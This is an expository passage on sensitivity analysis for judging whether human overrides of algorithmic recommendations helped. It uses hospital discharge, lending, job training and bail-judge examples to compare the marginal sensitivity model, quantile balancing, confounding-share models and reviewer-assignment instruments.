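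Under the sensitivity model, the analyst's weights may be off by a factor between 1/Λ and Λ, and the factor can differ from one patient to the next. The range therefore runs from the smallest to the largest weighted average that any permitted set of factors can produce. With 800 discharged patients there are 800 factors to choose, but Zhao and colleagues prove that the analyst only needs to search for a single threshold. To find the largest average, the analyst sorts the patients by outcome and tries each of the at most 800 thresholds, multiplying the weights above it by Λ and dividing the rest by Λ. To find the smallest average, the analyst divides the weights above the threshold and multiplies the rest.

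The largest average under the threshold rule corresponds to doctors who were as inclined as the limit allows to keep the patients who would do worst at home, so those patients are underrepresented among those discharged.

Unlike the no-assumption bounds, the marginal sensitivity model also gives a finite range for an outcome with no natural maximum, such as a medical bill. The model only changes the weights on observed outcomes, so the highest possible average is a weighted average of bills in the log and cannot exceed the largest of them.

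### Why the early bounds were too wide

In the hospital at Λ = 2, each discharged patient starts with a weight of 1/4. The threshold rule raises this to 1/2 for the 240 who deteriorated and lowers it to 1/8 for the 560 who did not. The weighted deterioration rate is 120/(120 + 70), or 63%, compared with 60% from the formula derived above.

The discrepancy arises because the weights add up to 190, but the discharged patients represent 200 kept ones. The log records how many patients the doctors kept, and unrecorded information cannot change that number. If the weights must add up to 200, the 240 patients still count for 120, but the other 560 must count for 80, and the rate is 120/200, or 60%. At the lower end, the unconstrained weights add up to 310, and the rate is 10% instead of the formula's 15%. Without the constraint, the range for the override value is −21 to +86 instead of the true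 −10 to +80, and the breakdown value is 1.31 instead of 1.5.

The problem gets worse when the record predicts outcomes well. Imagine a hospital with the same totals whose log also has a severity score. It discharged 200 patients with high scores, of whom 180 deteriorated, and 600 with low scores, of whom 60 did. It kept 50 patients with high scores and 150 with low ones, so the odds of an override were 1 to 4 in both groups. At Λ = 2, applying the formula to each group separately gives:

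- high scores: a rate between 80% and 95%, so 40 to 47.5 of the 50 would have deteriorated at home
- low scores: a rate between 5% and 20%, so 7.5 to 30 of the 150 would have

The total is 47.5 to 77.5 patients, which puts the override value between +7.5 and +37.5. The overrides therefore helped, and this holds for any Λ below 3. The unconstrained threshold rule still gives −21 to +86, the same range as without the score. To reach the upper end, it weights patients who deteriorated so heavily that people with high scores make up 49% of the weighted group, although they were 25% of the kept patients in the log.

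| Method, in the hospital with a severity score | Override value at Λ = 2 | Breakdown value |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule with no constraint | −21 to +86 | 1.31 |
| Weights must add up to 200 | −10 to +80 | 1.5 |
| Weights must also match the kept patients' scores | +7.5 to +37.5 | 3 |

The marginal sensitivity model limits how far a kept patient's risk can differ from that of discharged patients with the same record. Recorded features therefore narrow the range under this model, although they could not narrow the no-assumption bounds at all. Dorn and Guo find that when outcomes are normally distributed, the width of the range is proportional to the variation that the record leaves unexplained. If the record predicted outcomes perfectly, the range would be a single value at any Λ.

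### Quantile balancing

A real log would need a constraint for every recorded feature and every combination of features, and a continuous feature such as blood pressure requires infinitely many. Dorn and Guo report that Tan knew of these constraints but thought imposing them all was intractable. Zhao and colleagues left them out, which made their method fast but their intervals too wide. In one example Dorn and Guo constructed, the true range at Λ = 2 is −0.27 to +0.27, while the earlier method's interval widens without limit as the record explains more of the variation in outcomes.

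They show that one well-chosen constraint can replace all the others. For patients with the same record and an outcome that varies continuously, such as the cost of later care, the factors on their weights must average 1, because the log fixes the odds of an override for that record. If the analyst multiplies some weights by Λ and divides the rest by Λ, the average is 1 only if the raised share is 1/(Λ + 1). At Λ = 2, a third of the weights double and two-thirds halve, and 2/3 + 1/3 = 1. So for each record the threshold must sit at a known quantile, or point in the distribution of outcomes, which at Λ = 2 is the level that separates the worst third from the rest.

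In quantile balancing, the analyst uses the discharged patients to estimate this quantile for every record, then requires its weighted average among those patients to be the same as under the original weights. Dorn and Guo prove that adding any further constraint based on the record leaves the range unchanged, so the bounds are sharp. In the hospital with the severity score, the quantile at Λ = 2 is "deteriorated" for high scores, because 90% of those patients did, and "did not deteriorate" for low scores. Balancing it makes the weights of patients with high scores add up to 50, the correct total.

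Dorn and colleagues turn the same result into a formula for the worst average that a given record allows:

(1/Λ) × (average outcome) + (1 − 1/Λ) × (average of the worst 1/(Λ + 1) of outcomes)

At Λ = 2, the bound is halfway between the ordinary average and the average of the worst third. In the original hospital log, 30% of discharged patients deteriorated, so they make up 90% of the worst third. Halfway between 30% and 90% is 60%, the same figure found earlier.

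Looser bounds can change a conclusion. Dorn and Guo estimated the effect of union membership on pay for 668 American craftsmen and labourers in 1978, a comparison that could be biased if more skilled workers both get union jobs and earn more. Without allowing for that bias, they estimated that membership raised wages by about a quarter. At Λ = 2 their 90% interval still excluded zero, while the interval from the earlier method included it. The two intervals were close because the recorded characteristics predicted wages only weakly, but an analyst using the wider one would have called the finding fragile at Λ = 2. Loose bounds can also distort decisions about whom to treat. In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) criticise an earlier method by Kallus and Zhou for bounding the gain from a new policy too loosely and so recommending overly conservative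 policies.

### Allowing for chance

The ranges so far treat the rates in the log as exact. A different thousand patients would have produced somewhat different rates, so both ends of the range are estimates. If the hospital's patients are a sample from a larger population, then with ordinary standard errors the lower end stays above zero with 95% confidence only up to a Λ of about 1.2, compared with the breakdown value of 1.5 when the rates are treated as exact.

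With many types of record, the standard error becomes hard to calculate because it depends on the unknown factors as well. Zhao and colleagues avoid calculating it by using the percentile bootstrap, which imitates the effect of drawing a new sample:

1. Draw cases at random from the log, with replacement, until the new log is as large as the original.
2. Re-estimate the odds of an override for every record, and find the smallest and largest weighted averages for the chosen Λ.
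3. Repeat this many times.
4. For a 90% interval, take the 5th percentile of the smallest averages and the 95th percentile of the largest.

Zhao and colleagues prove that an analyst can validly look for the extremes inside each resample. This avoids building a separate interval for every permitted set of factors and taking their union, which would take far too long. The resulting interval is at least as wide as that union, so in large samples it covers the whole range with at least the stated probability.

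The intervals are less reliable in small samples. In their simulations with 200 cases, the 90% intervals had about the intended coverage when most cases had a reasonable chance of having their outcome observed. When some cases had almost no chance, the intervals missed more often than they should, and more so as Λ increased. Override logs can easily have this problem. If doctors keep nearly every patient of a certain type, the few they discharge get very large weights, and the result depends on what happened to those few people. Quantile balancing does not fix this. In one of Dorn and Guo's simulations with 500 cases, an interval meant to cover the true range 90% of the time did so about 85% of the time, even though its model for the quantiles was correct.

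### Two models instead of one

These intervals depend on the estimated odds of an override, so they may miss the true value if the analyst's model of those odds is wrong, even when Λ is right. When there is no unrecorded information, analysts usually guard against this error with a doubly robust estimator, such as the method of Coston and colleagues, which can be accurate even if one of its two models, of the decision or of the outcome, is wrong.

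Dorn and colleagues extend this protection to bounds, most simply for a yes/no outcome. The analyst estimates the deterioration rate for each type of discharged patient, puts it into the formula for q, and uses the model of the override odds to correct for errors in that rate. If the outcome model is right, the estimated bounds are sharp in large samples. If only the model of the odds is right, the bounds may be too wide but will still contain the truth, as long as Λ is large enough. The calculation needs only the two models used in an ordinary doubly robust estimate, and both can come from machine learning. It also replaces the bootstrap with a simple standard error. Dorn and Guo's original guarantees covered only continuous outcomes, so they excluded most override logs, which usually record whether something bad happened.

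For continuous outcomes the analyst also has to estimate the quantile used as a threshold. An error here is fairly harmless because it can only widen the range. The sharp upper end is the lowest value a formula takes over all possible thresholds, so a badly estimated threshold can make the upper end too high but never too low. The reverse holds at the lower end.

### Rosenbaum's model

Many published studies use an older model by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum, whose parameter Γ is easy to confuse with Λ. The marginal sensitivity model compares a patient's odds with the average odds for the same record, while Rosenbaum's compares the odds of two patients with the same record. In the hospital, the odds of being kept were 3 to 4 for frail patients and 1 to 8 for robust ones, so Γ is 6 although Λ is 3. Zhao and colleagues show that a limit of Γ implies that Λ is at most Γ, and that a limit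 of Λ implies that Γ is at most Λ squared, which here is 9. A breakdown value of 2 therefore indicates less robustness in terms of Γ than in terms of Λ, because two patients whose odds each differ from the average by a factor of 2 can differ from each other by a factor of 4. Rosenbaum designed his model for studies that match each treated person with similar untreated people. Researchers normally use it to test whether a treatment had no effect on anyone, and confidence intervals for the size of the effect usually require that it be the same for everyone. That assumption fits overrides poorly, since they may save one patient and harm the next. The marginal sensitivity model lets the effect differ from patient to patient.

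## How much influence should the missing facts be allowed?

The hospital's overrides certainly helped if Λ, the limit on how far missing facts could shift the odds of an override, is 1.2, but they may have done harm if it is 2. The log contains no evidence favoring either value. Jin and colleagues call the choice of Λ an unresolved problem and expect it to require knowledge of the particular application.

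### Recorded facts as a yardstick

One approach is to measure how much each recorded fact shifts the odds of a decision and assume the missing facts matter about as much. Jin and colleagues do this for Head Start, a US federal preschool programme for children from low-income families. Of the 3,826 children in their data, 755 attended Head Start, 2,020 went to another preschool and 1,051 went to none. They estimated each child's odds of being in each group from all the recorded characteristics, then again with one characteristic left out. The ratio of the two estimates shows how much that characteristic shifted the child's odds.

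For each characteristic, they took the 95th percentile of these ratios across the children in each of the three groups and kept the largest. The result was 1.5 for gender, 2.6 for the mother's aptitude test score and 3.6 for family income. They set Λ to the highest of these, 3.6. Their method recommended Head Start for no child when Λ was 1 and for a disadvantaged group when Λ was 3.6. That advice was stable for values of Λ between 1.5 and 4.

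Λ is supposed to cover every case, but the 95th percentile ignores the 5% of children whose odds moved most. Leaving out one characteristic probably also understates its influence, because related ones make up for it. The mother's schooling scores only 1.7, perhaps because her test score stays in the model. The overall figure also depends on a single variable, income, without which Λ would have been 2.6. Head Start exists for poor families, so income partly determines who can enrol, and few missing facts are likely to work like an eligibility rule.

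*Calibrated sensitivity models* (2024) defines its sensitivity parameter as the largest permitted ratio of unmeasured to measured confounding, and its estimates account for uncertainty in the measured part. The parameter's meaning therefore depends on which measured confounding the analyst uses for comparison, and the paper recommends that researchers justify that choice.

The yardstick has a more basic problem for overrides, as the hospital with a severity score shows. Its doctors kept 20% of patients with high scores and 20% of those with low scores. Leaving out the score changes nobody's odds of being kept, so the yardstick gives a Λ of 1 and the analyst reports that the overrides prevented exactly 20 deteriorations. The score is an excellent predictor of deterioration, but it has no influence on overrides because the doctors left it to the algorithm. If they also kept frail patients as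 readily as in the original example, the right value of Λ would be 3, and at 3 the range starts at zero.

A sensible doctor should accept what the algorithm makes of the recorded facts and override it only for something she sees at the bedside. Recorded facts will then barely affect the overrides in her log. If we use the confounding measured from recorded facts to limit how much influence the missing facts are allowed, the limit will be smallest just when the missing facts matter most. Allowing a multiple of the measured confounding doesn't help if it is zero.

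The yardstick can also greatly overstate the influence of the missing facts. If a ward kept every patient over 85 whatever the algorithm recommended, age would shift the odds without limit, although the missing facts might hardly matter. The yardstick seems reasonable when the log contains most of what reviewers look at and the gaps are accidental, such as a laboratory value that some doctors check and nobody enters. But an organisation that allows overrides so that people can act on facts the algorithm lacks has already assumed that the missing facts differ from the recorded ones.

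### Reporting only the breakdown value

An analyst can avoid choosing Λ by reporting the value at which the conclusion fails, 1.5 in the hospital case, and letting readers judge whether the missing facts could have had that much influence. This is useful when the value is very high or very low, since few readers would trust a conclusion that fails at 1.05 or dispute one that holds up to 20. Values in between are harder to judge because readers need the same knowledge of the reviewers that the analyst lacked.

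The breakdown value also concerns only the sign of the effect. Two hospitals could both have a value of 1.5 even if overrides prevented at most a handful of deteriorations at one and might have prevented hundreds at the other.

Comparing breakdown values across logs is risky too. Bonvini and Kennedy (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis via the Proportion of Unmeasured Confounding*, repeat a warning from the statistician James Robins that such numbers measure departures from different starting points. Assuming that no unrecorded fact matters is a weaker assumption in a study that recorded many facts than in one that recorded few. Yet the study that recorded more can look more fragile if adjusting for the extra facts brought its estimate closer to zero.

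To account for chance, researchers usually report the value at which a confidence interval, rather than the estimate, reaches zero. That value depends on the confidence level they pick. Bonvini and Kennedy prefer to estimate the breakdown point and put a confidence interval around it.

### Matching Λ to a range obtained another way

Analysts sometimes have a second range for the same quantity that does not depend on Λ. Jin and colleagues use one from the National Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) study, a US experiment in which 9,223 disadvantaged adults applied for job training and researchers followed their earnings for 30 months. The researchers assigned eligibility at random, but about 23% of people did not follow their assignment. 2,118 of the 6,133 eligible people did not take the training, and 43 of the 3,090 ineligible people got it anyway. People who took the training may have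 been more motivated or had fewer problems with childcare and health, so a comparison of trained and untrained people is confounded.

Eligibility was random, however, so it can serve as an instrument, something that changes who gets the training but affects earnings in no other way. It gives a range for the effect of training on people with a given education and earnings history, without assuming any limit on how they selected themselves into it. Jin and colleagues then ignored eligibility, calculated the marginal sensitivity model's range for each applicant, and raised Λ until, at 2.5, the range's lower end was no higher than the instrument's for 80% of applicants.

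The figure depends on choices in the method. The same rule gave 4.5 when it was used to match ranges for average earnings with and without training, instead of ranges for the difference that training made. The 80% threshold is also a choice. A more serious problem is that the rule measures the width of the reference range, not the strength of the confounding. In the invented hospital, a reference range with a lower end of −10 would give a Λ of 2. The lower end might be −10 because the doctors relied heavily on unrecorded facts, or only because the instrument affected few decisions and so left the range wide. A weaker instrument therefore produces a larger Λ, even with the same reviewers.

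The matched values of Λ were also too large to use. Jin and colleagues wanted a rule for offering training. The version designed to guarantee an improvement over no training offered it to almost nobody once Λ reached 1.5. The version that maximises average earnings in the worst case offered it to 4.6% of people at a Λ of 2.5. The rules they discuss in detail use values of 1, 1.5 and 2, all below the matched ones.

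If a trustworthy range for the override value already exists, an analyst can report it directly. Matching is more useful for using results from one log to analyze another. A hospital that had run an experiment on one ward could work out Λ there and apply it to a similar ward without an experiment, provided the doctors on both wards relied on unrecorded facts to the same degree.

### Limiting outcomes instead of decisions

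Λ sets a limit on how strongly the missing facts could have influenced decisions. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy argue in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* that this limit is hard to reason about for past decisions by judges, doctors or managers. Often more than one person's choice was involved. A loan goes ahead only if the bank offers it and the applicant accepts, and an analyst who understands the bank's rules may know little about why applicants say no.

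They limit the outcomes directly. Among cases with the same record, let p be the rate of bad outcomes where the log shows the outcome, and q the unknown rate where it does not. The analyst picks two numbers, a lower and an upper limit on the ratio q/p:

lower limit × p ≤ q ≤ upper limit × p

Limiting q/p formalises what lenders have long done informally when they estimate the missing default rate of rejected applicants by adjusting the rate among accepted ones. Research on New York bail judges uses a limit of the same kind, called κ. The marginal sensitivity model also implies limits on q/p, which an analyst can calculate from Λ. In the hospital example, letting the ratio range from 1/2 to 2 gives an override value between −10 and +80, the same as a Λ of 2. A ratio between 1/3 and 3 gives −20 to +140, which is wider than the −20 to +113 for a Λ of 3, because the marginal sensitivity model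 also restricts the patients who would have been fine.

A doctor may find the ratio easier to discuss than the odds. She can say that the patients she keeps would be perhaps twice as likely to get worse at home as similar patients she discharges, although she has an obvious motive to believe this.

#### The lending application

Rambachan and colleagues applied their limits to 372,346 applications for personal loans at Commonwealth Bank of Australia, from July 2017 to July 2019. The median loan was AU$10,000. The bank funded about a third of the applications. Of the funded loans, 2.0% defaulted within five months, but nobody knows how many of the others would have defaulted.

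They fixed the lower limit at 1 and varied the upper one. An upper limit of 2 therefore means that unfunded applicants were between one and two times as likely to default as funded applicants with the same record. They then evaluated a credit score built only from funded loans.

| What they measured | Missing facts play no part | Allowing for missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, all applicants | 0.143 | 0.138 to 0.182, upper limit 2 |
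| Ability to rank applicants by risk (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.637 | 0.575 to 0.705, upper limit 1.5 |
| Prediction error, incomes below the median | 0.169 | Above the error for higher incomes until the upper limit reaches 1.69 |
| Prediction error, incomes above the median | 0.136 | Below the error for lower incomes until the upper limit reaches 1.69 |

The paper calls the prediction error a mean square error, but the figures look like its square root. If 2% of people default, predicting 2% for everybody gives a mean square error of about 0.02, whose square root is 0.14. The upper end also fits this reading. If the two-thirds of applicants without loans defaulted at 4%, the overall rate would be 3.3%, and the square root of 0.033 is 0.18. So most of the extra error at the upper end seems to come from there being more defaults to predict.

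The breakdown value of 1.69 applies to the finding that the score is less accurate for people on lower incomes. On the other measure, the ability to rank applicants, the income groups barely differed to begin with, and their ranges overlap at an upper limit of 1.25. If the bank funded only the safest third of loan applications, switching from the ordinary score to one that assumes the worst case under an upper limit of 2 would change the decision for 10.1% of all applicants.

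The lower limit of 1 is a strong assumption. Some people turn down a bank's offer because a competitor made them a better one, and they may well be safer than those who accepted. For overrides, the same assumption would guarantee a positive value. If the 200 kept patients were at least as likely to deteriorate at home as the discharged ones, at least 60 of them would have done so, and the override value would be at least +20 whatever the upper limit. That conclusion would be wrong in the second hospital, which has the same log, because the kept patients there were safer than those sent home and the true value was zero.

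The ratio also works poorly when a few cases are extreme and bad outcomes are rare. Suppose 5% of the people in the missing group were certain to have a bad outcome for a reason nobody recorded, and the rest were like everyone else. If the usual rate is 30%, the group's rate rises to 33.5%, a ratio of 1.1. If the usual rate is 2%, as with the loans, the group's rate rises to 6.9%, a ratio of about 3.5. A single ratio for all types of record will therefore be too loose for the risky types or too tight for the safe ones.

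### Limiting how many overrides depend on missing facts

Bonvini and Kennedy limit the share of cases that are confounded. They suppose that an unknown share may be confounded to any degree, and that in the rest the decision is as good as random once the analyst has adjusted for the record. In one of their examples, a group of surgeons all look at a laboratory value that is in the data, and some also check another that is missing. Someone who knows the profession might be able to say how common the second check is, but would find it much harder to say by what factor it changes the odds.

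Their bounds cover the average effect of a treatment on everybody, but the idea carries over to override value. Let s be the share of the 200 overrides that depended on missing facts. The other overrides had nothing to do with risk, so those patients would have deteriorated at home at the discharged patients' rate of 30%. The confounded ones could have deteriorated at any rate from 0% to 100%. This gives:

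- fewest deteriorations at home: 200 × (1 − s) × 0.30 = 60 − 60s
- most deteriorations at home: 60 − 60s + 200s = 60 + 140s
- override value: from 20 − 60s to 20 + 140s

If a tenth of the overrides depended on missing facts, their value is between +14 and +34. The lower end reaches zero when this share, s, is a third, or about 67 of the 200 overrides. In the first hospital, the correct share is a half. Its log is what would result if the doctors had kept 100 patients because they were frail and another 100 for unrelated reasons. Of the second 100, 20 would be frail and 80 robust, the same mix as among the patients sent home. When s is a half, the range is −10 to +90, which contains the true value of 60.

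The calculation needs a further assumption, which Bonvini and Kennedy state in two versions. The weaker version is that, among cases with the same record and the same decision, the confounded ones have the same outcomes on average as the rest. They need it partly because finding the worst case without it would take too much computing. They argue that their bounds are cautious enough to hold under mild violations. The second hospital violates the assumption badly. Its doctors could truthfully say that none of their overrides for the 200 patients who argued for another night was based on a medical fact. An analyst would then set s to zero and report +20, when the right answer is 0, because the doctors had sent every frail patient home and so distorted the 30% used for comparison.

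Bonvini and Kennedy applied their method to a well-known study of right heart catheterisation, in which doctors pass a tube into the heart to monitor very ill patients. The data cover 5,735 intensive care patients at five US teaching hospitals, 2,184 of whom had the procedure within a day of arriving. After 30 days, 38.0% of the patients given the procedure had died, compared with 30.6% of the others. After adjustment for the recorded facts, the survival rate was 3.7 percentage points lower with the procedure. The range for this effect includes zero once 4.9% of patients are confounded (95% interval 1.5% to 8.3%). Under the weaker assumption, this threshold is 4.0%.

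Those figures assume the worst about each confounded patient. If the unseen outcomes could differ from the estimates by only half as much, the share rises to 11%. Bonvini and Kennedy say that whether 5% is a lot depends on medical knowledge. It seems low for a procedure that doctors choose at the bedside of critically ill people. The original study's sensitivity checks had suggested that its conclusion was robust.

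### Letting the influence vary between cases

Cui and Li's model combines the two ideas by exempting a chosen share of cases, δ, from the limit Λ. When δ is zero, it is the ordinary marginal sensitivity model. When Λ is 1, it is close to Bonvini and Kennedy's model, but without the assumption that confounded cases turn out like the others.

They applied it to a US health survey with 234 people who ate a lot of fish and 873 who ate little. Assuming no confounding, they estimated that eating a lot of fish multiplied the mercury in a person's blood by about four. They tried four values of Λ, up to 7.4. The effect remained statistically significant at all of them when δ was zero, up to 2.7 when δ was 5%, and up to 1.6 when it was 10%. At 20% it was no longer significant, even if the other 80% of cases had no confounding. A fifth of cases could therefore undo a conclusion that holds at a Λ of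 7.4 when δ is zero.

The same calculation works for the hospital if we treat the rates in the log as exact. If δ is 5%, no limit applies to 10 of the kept patients and 40 of those sent home. In the worst case for the doctors, those 10 would all have been fine at home and those 40 all deteriorated. That leaves 200 deteriorations among the other 760 discharged patients, a rate of 26%. At this rate, 50 of the other 190 kept patients would have deteriorated at home, and the override value is +10.

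| Share of cases with no limit (δ) | Override value if the rest have no confounding | Breakdown value of Λ for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +20 | 1.5 |
| 2% | +16 to +24 | 1.4 |
| 5% | +10 to +30 | 1.25 |
| 10% | 0 to +40 | 1 |

The conclusion that the overrides helped now fails at a share of 10%, compared with a third under Bonvini and Kennedy's assumption. Much of the earlier robustness came from assuming that missing facts had not distorted the comparison group.

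This last model best fits a log in which most overrides are routine and a few rest on a decisive fact. Suppose a patient mentions that nobody at home can give him his insulin, and any doctor who heard this would keep him. No finite Λ covers him, so using a single Λ for everyone would bring back the range of −40 to +160. With a δ of 5% and a Λ of 1.2 for everyone else, the range is +2 to +42. The ratio of outcomes can handle such a patient only if the usual rate of bad outcomes isn't too low. Bonvini and Kennedy's model can handle him, but it doesn't allow for the small influences, such as a general impression of how well someone looks, that probably affect many of the routine decisions.

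Cui and Li estimate an average effect in which a case counts for less the more one-sided its decision was, and not at all if the decision was certain. Without this weighting, a few extreme cases could push the average to any value when the outcome has no maximum, as with mercury levels. The weighting does not suit overrides, because it would drop the patient with the insulin, whose override may be among the most valuable in the log. Outcomes in override logs are usually yes or no, so an analyst can count every override equally, as in the table, and still get a finite range.

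The analyst still has to choose δ, but it is easier to investigate than Λ. Doctors can say how often something outside the record decided a case, and the hospital can check a sample of their answers against the notes. The hospital has to ask about the patients they sent home as well as the ones they kept, since the second hospital's error came from the patients who went home. If a decisive fact could lead only to an override, never to a discharge, the comparison group is sound and a share of 5% gives +17 to +27 instead of +10 to +30.

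## What outside evidence narrows the range?

Limits such as Λ and δ depend on judgement about the reviewers. An organisation with several reviewers may have evidence that needs less judgement, because some reviewers usually override much more often than others. If cases reach them more or less at random, the outcomes that one reviewer's decisions hide will show up among another reviewer's cases.

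### Relaxed and cautious doctors

Suppose the hospital randomly assigned 500 of its 1,000 patients to relaxed doctors and the other 500 to cautious ones, and their combined decisions produced the same log as before.

| | Relaxed doctors | Cautious doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Patients kept | 50 | 150 |
| Patients sent home | 450 | 350 |
| Deteriorated after going home | 140 | 100 |
| Deteriorations if all 500 had gone home | 140 to 190 | 100 to 250 |

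The last row applies the no-assumption count to each group, which for the relaxed doctors adds 0 to 50 to the known 140.

Because of the lottery, the two groups of patients were alike, apart from chance, in everything the log records and everything it omits. The same number in each group of 500 would therefore have deteriorated if everyone had gone home, and only 140 to 190 is possible for both. Following the algorithm would have led to 280 to 380 deteriorations across the hospital, compared with the 280 that happened. The override value is therefore between 0 and +100, half as wide as the original range of −40 to +160. The new range includes the true value of 60, since 170 patients in each group would have deteriorated at home.

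The instrument here is which doctors a patient sees. In the job training study, it was random eligibility. *Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model* (Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2026) attributes the general formula to James Robins and Charles Manski. The formula calculates the lowest and highest possible rates for each group, then uses the highest of the low values as the lower bound and the lowest of the high values as the upper bound. The Dane County analysis did the same with the two halves of its trial.

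In this case, both ends of the range come from the relaxed doctors' patients. The range is 100 wide because these doctors kept 10% of their patients, and that share is applied to all 1,000 patients. If they had kept nobody, their patients would have shown exactly what happens when everyone goes home, and the range would have shrunk to a single value. The lottery shows that between 40 and 90 of the cautious doctors' 150 kept patients would have deteriorated at home. It adds nothing about the relaxed doctors' own 50 overrides, any number of which might have been justified.

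Unlike the no-assumption bounds, this range can exclude zero. The overrides must have helped if the share of the relaxed doctors' patients who were discharged and deteriorated is larger than the share of all the hospital's patients who deteriorated. Here both shares are 28%, so the lower end is zero. If 30 of the 200 kept patients had deteriorated instead of 40, the range would have been +10 to +110.

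The lottery also distinguishes the two hospitals that had identical logs. At the second hospital, the doctors kept only robust patients and prevented no deteriorations. The same 50 and 150 overrides there would have left 130 and 110 deteriorations among the discharged patients, compared with 140 and 100 at the first, so the second hospital's range would be −20 to +80.

These exact figures understate the role of chance. If 340 of the 1,000 patients would deteriorate at home, a random half would contain 170 of them on average, but 162 or 178 would not be unusual.

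### How the comparison can fail

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) sets out the conditions under which reviewer assignment works as an instrument, including that reviewers make systematically different decisions. If both groups of doctors had kept 100 patients and seen 120 of the others deteriorate, the two halves would have given identical information and the range would have stayed at −40 to +160.

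Reviewers must also receive cases without regard to risk. If a triage nurse sends worrying patients to the cautious doctors, the relaxed doctors' patients will be healthier than average, and the comparison will understate how many of the cautious doctors' patients would have deteriorated at home. Analysts usually check for this by comparing the recorded characteristics of each reviewer's cases, but that cannot detect the problem in a hospital where all 1,000 records are the same.

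The hardest condition to guarantee, even with perfectly random assignment, is that the reviewer affects the outcome only through the logged decision. For example, cautious doctors may also telephone patients after discharge or arrange a visiting nurse. Discharge would then involve different care depending on the doctor, and fewer of the cautious doctors' discharged patients would deteriorate, regardless of which patients they had kept in the hospital.

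The data can sometimes show that the conditions don't all hold. If 200 of the cautious doctors' 350 discharged patients had deteriorated, then at least 200 of their 500 patients would have deteriorated had all been sent home, compared with at most 190 of the relaxed doctors' 500. No single rate fits both ranges, so at least one condition must be false, unless the gap is due to chance. Overlapping ranges are only weak evidence that the conditions hold.

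The bounds hold even if the cautious and relaxed doctors disagree about who is in danger. They don't require monotonicity, which many studies of judges assume. Here, monotonicity would mean that the cautious doctors keep everyone the relaxed doctors would keep, plus some others.

### Contraction

Contraction is an earlier way to learn from lenient reviewers. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) used it to compare bail judges with an algorithm. The analyst starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released, because their outcomes are known. The algorithm then detains the riskiest of these defendants until its release rate falls to that of a stricter group of judges. If judges receive cases at random, the analyst can compare the remaining misconduct with the misconduct among defendants the stricter judges released.

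In the hospital, the algorithm would start with the 450 patients the relaxed doctors discharged and keep 100 of them in the hospital, to match the 350 whom the cautious doctors sent home. Because the patients' records are identical, it could only choose those 100 at random, which would leave about 109 deteriorations among the remaining 350. The cautious doctors' 350 patients had 100 deteriorations, so their extra caution did slightly better than choosing at random.

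Contraction avoids guessing at missing outcomes, but it tests a mixture of the doctors' and the algorithm's decisions, because the relaxed doctors remove 50 patients before the algorithm makes any choice. It leaves open what would have happened to those 50, and it cannot test a rule more lenient than the most lenient reviewers. It therefore cannot test the hospital's algorithm, which recommends sending everybody home.

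### Sixty-two bail judges

Angelova and colleagues go further and estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Their data cover 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. A core group of judges works daytime shifts, and others cover nights, weekends and holidays. Within a shift, judges are assigned almost at random, so the comparisons adjust for shift and time. Defendants before different judges had similar recorded characteristics.

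The algorithm scores each defendant from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention for anyone who scores 6 for new arrest, about 16% of cases. The judges rejected 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release. They usually decided before the hearing, which took place by video and rarely lasted five minutes, so most of what they knew came from the pretrial report, which the researchers also had.

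They estimate the misconduct rate of everyone whom the algorithm would have released, counting a missed court date or a new arrest as misconduct, in five steps:

1. Take all defendants whose risk score is below some cutoff.
2. For each judge, calculate the share of these defendants the judge released and the misconduct rate among those released.
3. Plot the 62 judges, fit a line through them, and extend it to a release rate of 100%. The height of the line there estimates the misconduct rate if everyone below the cutoff went free.
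4. Repeat this for other cutoffs, which gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at each possible release rate.
5. Compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

For the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, the line reaches 13.8% (standard error 0.8). For all defendants it reaches 14.7% (standard error 1.0).

#### What the extrapolation assumes

Random assignment justifies comparing the judges with each other, but extending the line also requires assuming that the pattern among judges who release, say, 80% to 95% of a group continues to 100%. That assumption would fail if the last few defendants, whom even the most lenient judges detain, were unusually dangerous. Suppose the most lenient judge releases 95% of defendants and 15% of those released commit misconduct. The rate if all defendants were released could then be anywhere from about 14% to 19%,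 a range wider than the 2.4 percentage points by which the average judge trailed the algorithm.

In practice the gap is often smaller. At the lower risk scores, at least one judge generally released everybody, so the line needs little extrapolation beyond the data. Fitting a curve that gives more weight to the most lenient judges produced estimates of 12.8% and 13.5%, both about a point lower than with the straight line. The lower estimates make the algorithm look better, so the judges' poor showing was not due to the straight line.

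The method does not need monotonicity, and these judges would fail that assumption, which holds that they all rank defendants the same way and differ only in strictness. If it held, judges who released more people would have higher misconduct rates among the released. The fitted relationship between the two rates was flat, and some judges had far more misconduct than others at similar release rates.

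#### What the judges' overrides achieved

An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, with a standard error of 6.1 percentage points. About 69% did worse than a rule that released the same share of people at random, though the standard error on that estimate is 14.1 points. These estimates account for noise in the judges' individual results, which were generally too imprecise to tell reliably whether any one judge did better or worse.

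The differences between judges nevertheless persisted when Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge whose earlier cases predicted a misconduct rate one point above the algorithm's was, on average, 0.69 points above it in the later half. Judges' experience, gender, race and political affiliation did not predict performance. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, but with only 62 judges and eight separate comparisons, one might well look significant by chance.

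The weaker judges erred partly by overreacting. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, tracks judges who had just heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Over the next two work periods, the weaker judges' release rate for other defendants fell by about 12 percentage points, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to the aggravating factors that pretrial officers had noted.

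Angelova and colleagues checked whether the judges had goals other than reducing misconduct. The results were similar when the analysis counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests, and 91% of judges still did worse when it weighted each kind of misconduct by its social cost. The stronger judges also tended to have smaller racial disparities among defendants with the same risk.

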